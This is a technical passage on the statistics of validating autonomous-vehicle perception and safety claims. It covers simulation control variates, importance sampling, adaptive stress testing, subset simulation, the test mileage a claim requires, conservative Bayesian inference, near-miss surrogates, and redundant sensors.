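Inserting this and writing ρ for the correlation C/(σ_F σ_G) leads to

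variance = σ_F²/n × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k))

Without the simulator, the variance would be σ_F²/n. Real tests alone would therefore match the variance above if their number were n divided by the expression in brackets. If ρ is 0, that number is n, so the simulator contributes nothing. If ρ is 1, it is n + k, so each extra simulation reduces the variance as much as a real test would.

### What 138 real runs achieved

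*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to recorded drives and a simulator that reconstructs each recorded scene. The data comprised 138 paired episodes at intersections and 781 extra simulated ones. The control variate reduced the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9 per cent. Matching that precision with real drives alone would require 138/(1 − 0.829) = 807 episodes.

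With the reported correlation of 0.995, the formula gives about 870 episodes, fairly close to the reported 807, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.988. Even a perfect simulator could not have exceeded 138 + 781 = 919 episodes.

The next table shows how much depends on the correlation. It gives the number of real runs whose work 138 paired runs would do.

| Correlation | With 781 extra simulations | With unlimited simulations |
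|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 184 |
| 0.8 | 303 | 383 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
| 0.99 | 826 | 6,935 |

At a correlation of 0.5, running more simulations hardly helps, so the team would do better to improve the simulator. At 0.99, the number of simulations is the main limit.

The driving case favoured agreement between simulation and reality, because the same driving software produced both results and the simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the real drive. The other cars were therefore probably in much the same places, which alone would make the closest distances similar. A high correlation between those distances does not show that the perception component responded to rendered cars as it did to real ones.

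Luo and colleagues also report a case where the simulator barely helped. They measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, using 200 paired runs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between paired results was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3 per cent.

They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 in one version. But they could not reuse the training runs in the estimate, and the best version had a variance only 6 per cent below that of a plain average of all 200 real runs, about the same reduction as 13 more real runs would give. Luo and colleagues report a benefit equivalent to 38 per cent more real tests, but they do not seem to count the runs used for training.

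### Using data without pairs

Developers often have much more data than they can pair. They may have results from older software, from another country, or from simulated scenes that nobody has driven. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, use such data to train a network f that predicts the real result from cheap information about a scene. They then calculate

estimate = average of f over extra scenes + average of (F − f) over real runs

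Suppose f predicts an average closest distance of 9 m over 1,000 extra scenes. On 100 real runs, its predictions are 0.6 m too high on average, so the estimate is 8.4 m. The second term removes the average error of f, even if f was trained on data from a poor simulator. For this to work, the real runs in the second term must not be used to train f, and both they and the extra scenes must follow the operational profile. The older and foreign data may influence f but do not enter the averages.

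If there are m extra scenes and n real runs, the variance is

variance = variance of f / m + variance of (F − f) / n

The first part shrinks as the team adds scenes, which takes little effort. The second depends on how well f tracks the differences between real runs. Across tasks in driving and robot manipulation, the largest reduction in variance was 38.4 per cent, which means that 100 real runs gave an estimate as precise as about 162 would have given alone. This reduction is much smaller than in the intersection case, but the tasks differ, and the method can use data that paired control variates cannot.

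### Why rare failures gain less

The large savings in *Sim2Val* concern averages of quantities that vary in every run. For failures, F is 1 if the real system fails and 0 if it passes, and G is the same for the simulation. When failures are rare, the correlation depends on both kinds of simulator error:

ρ² ≈ (share of real failures that also occur in simulation) × (share of simulated failures that also occur in reality)

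False confidence lowers the first share and false alarms lower the second. In the invented table at the start, the shares are 18/30 and 18/48, so ρ² is about 0.22, or 0.21 without the approximation. Although 95.8 per cent of the verdicts agree, the 1,000 pairs would give only about as precise an estimate as 1,260 real runs, even with unlimited simulations.

A comparison of two simulations in *Sim2Val* supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues used less demanding runs, in which other vehicles follow a fixed path, to predict the results of more demanding runs in which they react. At intersections, the two kinds of run had a correlation of only about 0.43 on whether the time to collision fell below one second. With that correlation, even unlimited fixed-path runs can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 18 per cent, unless the team also trains a model to improve the correlation.

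The method does not work when the paired data contain no real failure. With a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, a million paired encounters would probably contain none. Every F is then 0, so the estimated covariance and β are also 0. The formula returns a failure probability of 0 with a variance of 0, the same false certainty that resampling gives when the data contain no failures.

Engineers might try to avoid this by assuming a correlation instead of estimating it. But the failures that matter most are those that the simulator does not show:

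P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(failure in reality but not in simulation)

Enough simulations can make the first term on the right very precise, but only paired real runs provide evidence about the second. If n pairs contain no case of false confidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n for the second term. Lowering that bound to 2 × 10⁻⁷ would again require 15 million real encounters, as many as without a simulator. To need fewer, the team would have to justify a limit on false confidence another way, for instance from the physics of the sensor.

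A continuous measure, such as the closest distance, avoids the problem of having only zeros, but a good estimate of its average is little guide to its extremes. In the intersection case, the reported variances imply that individual distances had a standard deviation of about 12 m, assuming the distances are in metres. With a correlation of 0.988, the part of the distance that the simulator could not predict had a standard deviation of about 1.9 m. An error of that size hardly matters for an average near 10 m, but if a car stops 1 m from a pedestrian in simulation, it could mean that the real car would hit the pedestrian.

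Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates average performance, and they leave the extremes to future work. They also assume that the test scenes are a random sample of real use, whereas developers often collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose. Such scenes would provide more failures for estimating the correlation, but developers would then need exposure weights for them.

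## Sampling rare failures in simulation

Even a simulator that matched reality perfectly would need an enormous number of runs to measure a rare failure. If engineers draw scenes at random and count failures, the relative standard error of the result is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures. For a failure probability P, the number of runs is

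N = (1 − P) / (P × 0.1²)

This gives about 10⁸ runs for P = 10⁻⁶, and 5 × 10⁸ for the pedestrian limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

A very simple simulator can complete that many runs. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports simulating an intersection roughly 800 million times in three weeks, which produced about 5,000 failures. Commercial software is much slower. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of an automated truck's planner, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take about 150 years.

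### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Moss and colleagues, who tested the runway detector in X-Plane, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. One example may be enough for an engineer to repair a detector, but a safety claim requires the probability. The runway test showed that the share of failures in a search does not provide this probability.

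Knowing the most likely failure is also not enough to estimate the total probability of failure. The most likely sequence of errors may have a probability of only 10⁻¹², but if a million other sequences are about as likely, the total is about 10⁻⁶.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A search program runs the system step by step and chooses a disturbance at each step, such as an error in a pedestrian's reported position. A model gives the probability p of each disturbance, and the program receives a reward:

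- log p for each disturbance while the run continues
- 0 when the system fails
- −α if the run ends without a failure, where α is a large number

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure has the highest total reward. Suppose a crash can result from either two errors with a probability of 0.01 each or five milder errors with a probability of 0.1 each. The total rewards are −9.2 and −11.5, so the two larger errors score higher. Many versions also subtract a multiple of the closest distance to another road user, so that a near miss scores better than an uneventful run. The program learns by trial and error which disturbances increase the reward.

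Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied the method to a lidar system that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. In one scene, they gave each lidar point on a turning car a 10 per cent chance of disappearing. The program found that removing 15 points at a single moment turned the car's detected heading by almost 180°, so the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An existing attack on detectors removed 112 points. Under this model, each additional missing point makes a sequence nine times less likely, so the 97 extra points make the attack about 10⁹² times less likely than the 15-point failure. That ratio holds only if points disappear independently, but a splash of dirty water could block a hundred neighbouring points at once.

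They then added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes. A failure meant a lost track, a position error above 2 m or a predicted end point more than 15 m off. In rain of 5 to 15 mm/h, adaptive stress testing found failures in 31.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 22.1 per cent for random search. In rain of 20 to 40 mm/h, the figures were 51.2 and 25.1 per cent, respectively. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so some of the advantage came from extra computing time.

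### A commercial truck planner

Warner and colleagues tested whether such searches also work on commercial software. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort its reported position. The errors grow with distance, and at 50 m the reported distance has a standard deviation of 2 m. In 2,000 plain runs, the commercial planner never hit the other vehicle, while a simple textbook driver model hit it in 40.1 per cent.

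One study compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based sampling generates whole sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains a generative model on those, and repeats the process.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | – | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
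| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but most followed a similar pattern. Its error sequences were also much less likely under the noise model, with an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. The paper emphasises that 300 runs were enough to find failures, but each method first needed 1,000 training runs, and adaptive stress testing needed further runs to choose its settings.

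The study gives no failure probability. By the rule of three, its 2,000 runs without a failure show only that the probability is below about 0.15 per cent under the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues treat those errors as an upper limit, which assumes that a sensor with smaller errors would be at least as safe. This may not hold if the errors persist, because a small error that keeps its sign can do more harm than larger ones that cancel out, as the 1° heading error showed. The noise model also leaves out missed and phantom vehicles.

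The collisions are still useful for debugging. Warner and colleagues grouped the error sequences by shape and reconstructed a typical sequence for each of three groups. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario the team tried. Torc Robotics supported the study and employs three of its authors.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a probability, testers can deliberately make failures more common and then correct for it. In importance sampling, p is the probability of a scene or error sequence x in real use, and q is its probability in the test. Testers draw N runs from q, called the proposal, and calculate

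P ≈ (1/N) × Σ over failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

Each run has weight p(x)/q(x), so if the test makes a kind of run 500 times more common than it really is, each failure of that kind counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose dense fog occurs in one of 1,000 pedestrian encounters, and the detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in it. The testers don't know the 10 per cent. They simulate 1,000 encounters, half of them in fog:

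| | Share in real use, p | Share in test, q | Weight p/q | Misses in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50 |
| Clear air | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴, with a relative standard error of about 14 per cent. Plain sampling would need over 500,000 runs for the same precision.

A single miss in clear air would add 1.998 / 1,000, or about 0.002, to the estimate, making it 21 times as high. A good proposal therefore has to make failures common without making any plausible failure much rarer than in real use.

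The perfect proposal would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every weight would then equal P, but constructing this proposal requires knowing P. Adaptive methods approximate the perfect proposal in stages. In the cross-entropy method, testers run a batch, pick the most dangerous few per cent of runs, fit the next proposal to those runs using their weights, and repeat until failures become common.

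### A braking system that almost never fails

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) replaced rendered images with a perception error model, fitted to a YOLO detector's results on 37,498 labelled obstacles from KITTI. In their CARLA simulation, a car followed 15 m behind another at 70 km/h until the car in front braked sharply. The rear car braked only when the error model reported an obstacle within 10 m, and a gap below 2 m counted as a crash.

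The adaptive proposal depends on the distance between the cars. It learned to leave detection almost unchanged while the cars were far apart and to make misses more common when braking became urgent. The comparison method used a detection probability of 50 per cent in every frame, regardless of distance. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Runs in final estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
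|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Flat 50% detection | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Flat 50% detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat proposal produced the most crashes and the worst estimate. A realistic crash has misses only in the few frames that matter and normal detection in the rest. The flat proposal generates misses in about half of the 100 frames, so it practically never produces such a run. Its crashes contain dozens of unnecessary misses and therefore have almost no weight in the estimate. The same realistic crashes are absent from all ten repetitions, so the ten estimates are fairly close to each other but far too low. With 100 runs, the standard error is 18 per cent of the estimate for the flat proposal and 76 per cent for the adaptive one, so a tester who chose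 the method with the smaller relative error would choose the worse one.

The adaptive estimate took only another 1,000 runs for learning, but 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is too small to check by plain sampling. The estimate also assumes that each frame's error is independent of the last, given the distance and the other inputs of the error model. If something covered the lens for a second in one of a billion such situations and caused a crash, the probability would be 10⁻⁹, or 200,000 times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the KITTI labels omit weather and time of day and that their model cannot produce phantom objects.

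### What has improved since 2022

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find proposals that depend on the system's state. They tested these on a controller that balances a pendulum, but early attempts with many disturbances per step failed.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) changes how the proposal is trained. The method keeps a set of runs and generates a new candidate for each. The candidate always replaces the run if its weight is higher, and otherwise replaces it with a probability equal to the candidate's weight divided by the run's. These weights include a smooth score for closeness to failure, so near misses also guide the search. The method then fits the proposal to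 the updated set.

They compared the methods on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of a reference value from ten million plain runs.

| System | Reference failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | 2022 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
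| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The 2024 method was the most accurate on all four systems. The reference value for the pendulum is based on only about 196 failures and is uncertain by about 7 per cent, so this test cannot distinguish an error of 6 per cent from a smaller one. The F-16 case is the hardest, with six disturbances in each of 200 steps. None of the systems includes a neural perception component, and the aircraft collision test assumes perfect perception.

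### Multilevel splitting

Another way to estimate a rare event is to divide it into a chain of less rare ones. This is called multilevel splitting, and engineers often use a form of it known as subset simulation. If F₁ contains F₂, F₂ contains F₃, and so on up to the failure F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × …

Suppose testers simulate 1,000 pedestrian encounters and record the closest distance between car and pedestrian in each. In the worst 100, the distance is below 12 m, so the probability of the car coming that close is about 0.1. The testers copy these 100 encounters, change the copies slightly, and keep only changes that leave the distance below 12 m and the mix of encounters in proportion to real use. This gives 1,000 new encounters, all within 12 m. The worst 100 of these might be within 7 m, and the testers repeat the procedure from there. If, after five levels with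 a probability of 0.1 each, 20 per cent of encounters end in a collision, the estimated collision probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

This takes about 6,000 runs. If the runs were all independent, the relative standard error would be about 22 per cent, and plain sampling would need ten million runs to achieve the same error. The true error is larger because the modified copies resemble each other.

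The method needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. Moss and colleagues could not use the method effectively on their runway detector because the output was only "failure" or "no failure". *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples of correct and failed outputs. On a classifier of handwritten digits, its error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation, which systematically overestimated the failure probability. But testers need existing examples of failures to learn the score, and handwritten digits are much simpler than street scenes.

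A poorly chosen score can remove a whole class of failures at the first level. Suppose a detector gets gradually worse in rain but abruptly fails for people with umbrellas. Rainy encounters come closer to a collision, so the testers keep them. Encounters with umbrellas look safe unless the detector fails, so the testers will probably discard them all. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe a related problem in which the modified copies stay trapped near one kind of failure. They address it by keeping samples in several directions at each level.

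Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use subset simulation and similar techniques in driving tests. They named the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation.

### Failures that the proposal never visits

The pendulum can fall left or right. In the 2024 comparison, the cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by 54 per cent on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points between trials. More runs with the same proposal would have made this wrong estimate look even more certain.

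Corso and colleagues had the same problem with a single proposal, which gave estimates 51 per cent too low. Using two proposals, each specialised in one direction, reduced the average error to 4 per cent. Engineers know that a pendulum can fail in two directions, but nobody has a list of all the ways a pedestrian detector can fail.

Testers can limit every weight to 10 by drawing a tenth of the runs from p itself. If N runs contain no failure outside the known kinds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(0.1 × N) = 30/N on the probability of all the unknown kinds together. Bringing this below 2 × 10⁻⁷ takes 150 million runs, ten times as many as plain sampling needs. Importance sampling therefore saves runs when estimating the probability of failures it can find, but not when bounding the probability of others.

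### Weights in long simulations

Weights also become unstable when a run contains many random choices, because each choice multiplies the weight by another ratio. Suppose the real error in each frame follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proposal shifts its mean by 0.5. The average squared weight, which is 1 if p and q are the same, then grows as follows:

| Frames | Average squared weight |
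|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

With 100 frames, a few runs can determine the whole estimate. State-dependent proposals reduce this problem by shifting only the errors that matter.

Rare large weights also make the usual standard error unreliable, because it is calculated from the same runs and is too small if none of them has a large weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, though the guarantee still assumes that p is correct.

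### When the assumed world is wrong

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer note that engineers usually base p on real data or expert knowledge. In the fog example, p includes the assumption that dense fog occurs in one of 1,000 encounters. The same 1,000 simulated runs give very different results under other assumptions:

| Assumed share of encounters in dense fog | Weight of a foggy run | Estimated miss probability | Relative standard error |
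|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁵ | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁴ | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 10⁻³ | 14% |

A tenfold error in the frequency of fog causes a tenfold error in the result, and the standard error does not include it. Running more simulations would not correct it, because the error is in the weights. Testers need weather records and driving data that show how many encounters happen in dense fog. If the ODD excludes dense fog, they need to know how often the vehicle enters it without detecting it.

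Errors in p can also compound over a sequence of frames. If a crash requires 20 independent misses in a row, and the miss probability per frame is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the crash is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. Estimates as small as 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ are therefore extremely sensitive to the error model.

Testers can at least show this sensitivity without running new simulations. They can recalculate the weights of the existing runs for several plausible versions of p and report the range of results. This works as long as the original proposal covered the conditions that become more common, so testers should include dense fog in the simulation even if they believe it is very rare.

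## How much testing a rare-event claim needs

The pedestrian limit requires 15 million encounters without a miss. At 0.5 encounters per hour, that takes 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software in that time. A single miss would raise the total to 23.7 million encounters and add 20 years.

### The mileage calculation

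Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for whole vehicles in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

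Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for less severe outcomes and for stronger claims:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
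| The rate is lower than the human rate, for a car that is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives a car that really is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance of passing. It follows from

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The difference between the two rates is squared, so a small improvement is very hard to demonstrate. For a car that is 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

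These totals assume that the human fatality rate is known exactly and stays constant. But it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so by the end of a long test, the benchmark could reflect the drivers and cars of an earlier decade.

### The argument from 1993

Strigini (2021) called the RAND result "not news" in slides for a talk, because software researchers had made the same argument in two 1993 papers. In one of them, a NASA paper titled *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Such a computer fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

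Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see while fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing because it would so rarely cause a failure.

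The other paper, by Littlewood and Strigini, used Bayesian statistics. If an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failure. After 30,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of completing another 30,000 without failure, but only a 1 per cent chance of completing another 3 million. A test record can therefore justify high confidence in failure-free operation only over a period much shorter than the test, but a successful car model will drive far more hours in service than in testing.

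### What robotaxi mileage can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. The table applies the human rates above to 100 million miles.

| Outcome | Expected in 100 million miles at the human rate | Highest count that shows a lower rate with 95% confidence |
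|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | None, because even zero is not enough |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 62 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 167 |

A fleet with the human death rate would have a 34 per cent chance of completing 100 million miles without a death, and an 11 per cent chance of completing 200 million. Mileage on this scale can therefore show a clear reduction in crashes and injuries, but even zero deaths would not show that the fleet has a lower death rate. A lower crash rate would not show this either, because the remaining crashes may be of a different kind. For example, a car that never tailgates but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian could have fewer crashes than human drivers but cause more deaths.

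The comparison also needs a suitable human benchmark. The rates in the table cover all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, while robotaxis drive in selected cities. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human rate from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers on the first figure and better on the second. Injury counts also vary more than the table assumes, because several people can be hurt in one crash.

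For the pedestrian detector, driving 100 million miles at 25 miles per hour would take 4 million hours and include 2 million encounters. If the detector missed nobody, the upper bound on its miss probability would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, still 7.5 times the limit. The operator would also need ground truth for all those encounters, since most misses do not end in a crash.

### Starting from a prior belief

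Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores the reasons developers already have to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. Bayesian statistics can include these reasons as a prior distribution, which represents how likely the assessor considers each failure rate before the test. But when a test has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify in detail.

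Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only three inputs:

- a design goal ε for the failure rate, stricter than the limit p that the test has to demonstrate
- the assessor's prior confidence θ that the car meets the goal
- a lowest possible failure rate, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst

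Many prior distributions are compatible with these inputs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After n miles without a failure, the worst case is that the car either just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is just worse than the limit. The assessor's confidence in the limit is then

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a confidence of 95 per cent, this gives approximately

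n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In their worked example, Zhao and colleagues take the death rate for human driving, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, as the limit and a rate a hundred times lower as the goal. Their results are in the first and third rows of the table, and the other two rows are calculated from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to show that it is at least as safe |
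|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50 per cent prior confidence, the method requires almost the same mileage as Kalra and Paddock's. With 90 per cent, it requires about a quarter of the mileage, and with 95 per cent the assessor believes the claim before the test begins. In the pedestrian example, 90 per cent prior confidence in a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would reduce the 15 million encounters to about 3.8 million.

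Prior confidence no longer reduces the required mileage if a failure occurs. With 90 per cent prior confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, far more than the 435 million without a prior. This happens because a car that meets the goal might have a death rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which would make a death almost impossible. A death is therefore strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor could justify a lowest possible rate of 10⁻¹¹, the requirement would fall to about 710 million miles.

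A single failure can weaken the claim even more when a component can fail in two ways. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to overrule the planner, and that can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. If the assessor sets a lowest possible value only for the total failure probability, a good monitor might make only one of these errors. One error of the other kind would then show that the monitor is not good, and no amount of further testing would restore confidence. If the assessor sets a separate lowest value for each kind of error, the required amount of testing is finite again.

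It is also finite if the records do not distinguish the two kinds of error. An assessor with poorer data can therefore reach a more favourable conclusion about the same monitor, which Salako and Muhammad regard as dangerously optimistic. Records for a pedestrian detector thus have to distinguish misses from phantom pedestrians.

The claim then depends on the evidence for the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the track record of similar systems, specifically the proportion of those passing the same checks that later proved free of safety faults over long service. They also suggest adding a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. Simulation results can add to the confidence.

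These sources are weaker for learned perception. No long series of pedestrian detectors has demonstrated a miss probability near 10⁻⁹, and even a simple braking subsystem has to detect a person in the road. The assessor also can't base the prior on the same miles that later count as test evidence. In a 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. The method is mainly useful for making this dependence visible, and it cannot supply the missing evidence.

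### Near misses and other surrogate events

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so testers can measure their frequency with far less driving. To get a crash rate, they multiply:

crashes per hour = near misses per hour × P(crash, given a near miss)

Suppose that in 10,000 hours a car has 100 near misses with pedestrians and no crash. The near-miss rate is about 0.01 per hour. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/100 on the probability that a near miss ends in a crash, so the upper bound on the crash rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Applying the rule directly to the 10,000 crash-free hours gives the same bound. Counting near misses therefore reduces the testing needed only if the testers know the probability of a crash per near miss from another source. To support a limit of 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, they would have to know that at most one near miss in a million ends in a crash.

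Records of human driving could provide such a ratio, but it may not apply to a car with a learned detector. A driver who almost hits a pedestrian has usually noticed them late and braked hard, whereas a detector may not detect the pedestrian at all, in which case the car would not brake even late.

Extreme value theory estimates the second factor from the near misses themselves. Testers record the closest distance between car and pedestrian in each encounter, keep all the cases below a threshold such as 2 m, and examine how quickly they become rarer as the distance shrinks. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that a near miss comes at least y metres closer than the threshold is approximately

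(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the curve. Testers fit both to the near misses and then calculate the probability for y = 2 m, which is a collision. With σ = 0.3 m, the result depends strongly on ξ:

| ξ | P(collision, given a near miss) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻³ |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so these three rows would be hard to tell apart from the data, although the first and last differ by a factor of more than 300. At ξ = −0.15, the formula gives a collision probability of zero.

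More near misses would reduce this uncertainty, but the method also assumes that crashes are a more extreme form of the process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a detector that reports pedestrians a little late, since a longer delay turns a near miss into a crash, but not for one that recognises almost everyone in good time and never recognises a person lying on the road. With such a detector, the measured distances can be normal until the crash. Testers who use near misses therefore have to show that each cause of a missed detection also appears in milder forms.

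Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the system, are another popular surrogate. Developers can plot their falling frequency over time and extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues consider this useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. Developers usually fix the most frequent causes first, so the frequency can fall steeply while a rare and deadly cause remains.

### Two sensors instead of one

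Redundancy could reduce the required testing the most. If a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 encounters per channel, whereas demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million. Mobileye, a maker of automated driving systems, builds one perception subsystem from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and similarly argues that validating each separately takes far less data than validating the combination.

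The calculation is very sensitive to shared causes of failure. If 1 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that also makes the other channel miss, the probability that both miss is

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a hundred times the value for independent channels and five times the limit in the pedestrian example.

Such a share can arise without any common component if the same conditions are difficult for both channels. Suppose both work perfectly except in heavy rain at night, which accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, and each misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in those conditions. Each channel then has an average miss probability of 10⁻⁴. Even if their misses in the rain are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶ of all encounters.

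Radar needs no light, so darkness and glare don't affect it, which is some reason to expect the two channels to have different weaknesses. But they may share a clock, tracking software or training labels. If the annotators overlooked people in wheelchairs, for example, both networks may have learned not to detect them.

Measuring the shared part takes slightly more encounters than testing the pair directly. The pair meets the 2 × 10⁻⁷ target only if at most 0.19 per cent of each channel's misses are common to both. To show this, testers would have to collect about 1,600 camera misses and find that the radar had detected the pedestrian every time. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, that takes about 16 million encounters. The 30,000 encounters that validate a single channel would contain only about three misses.

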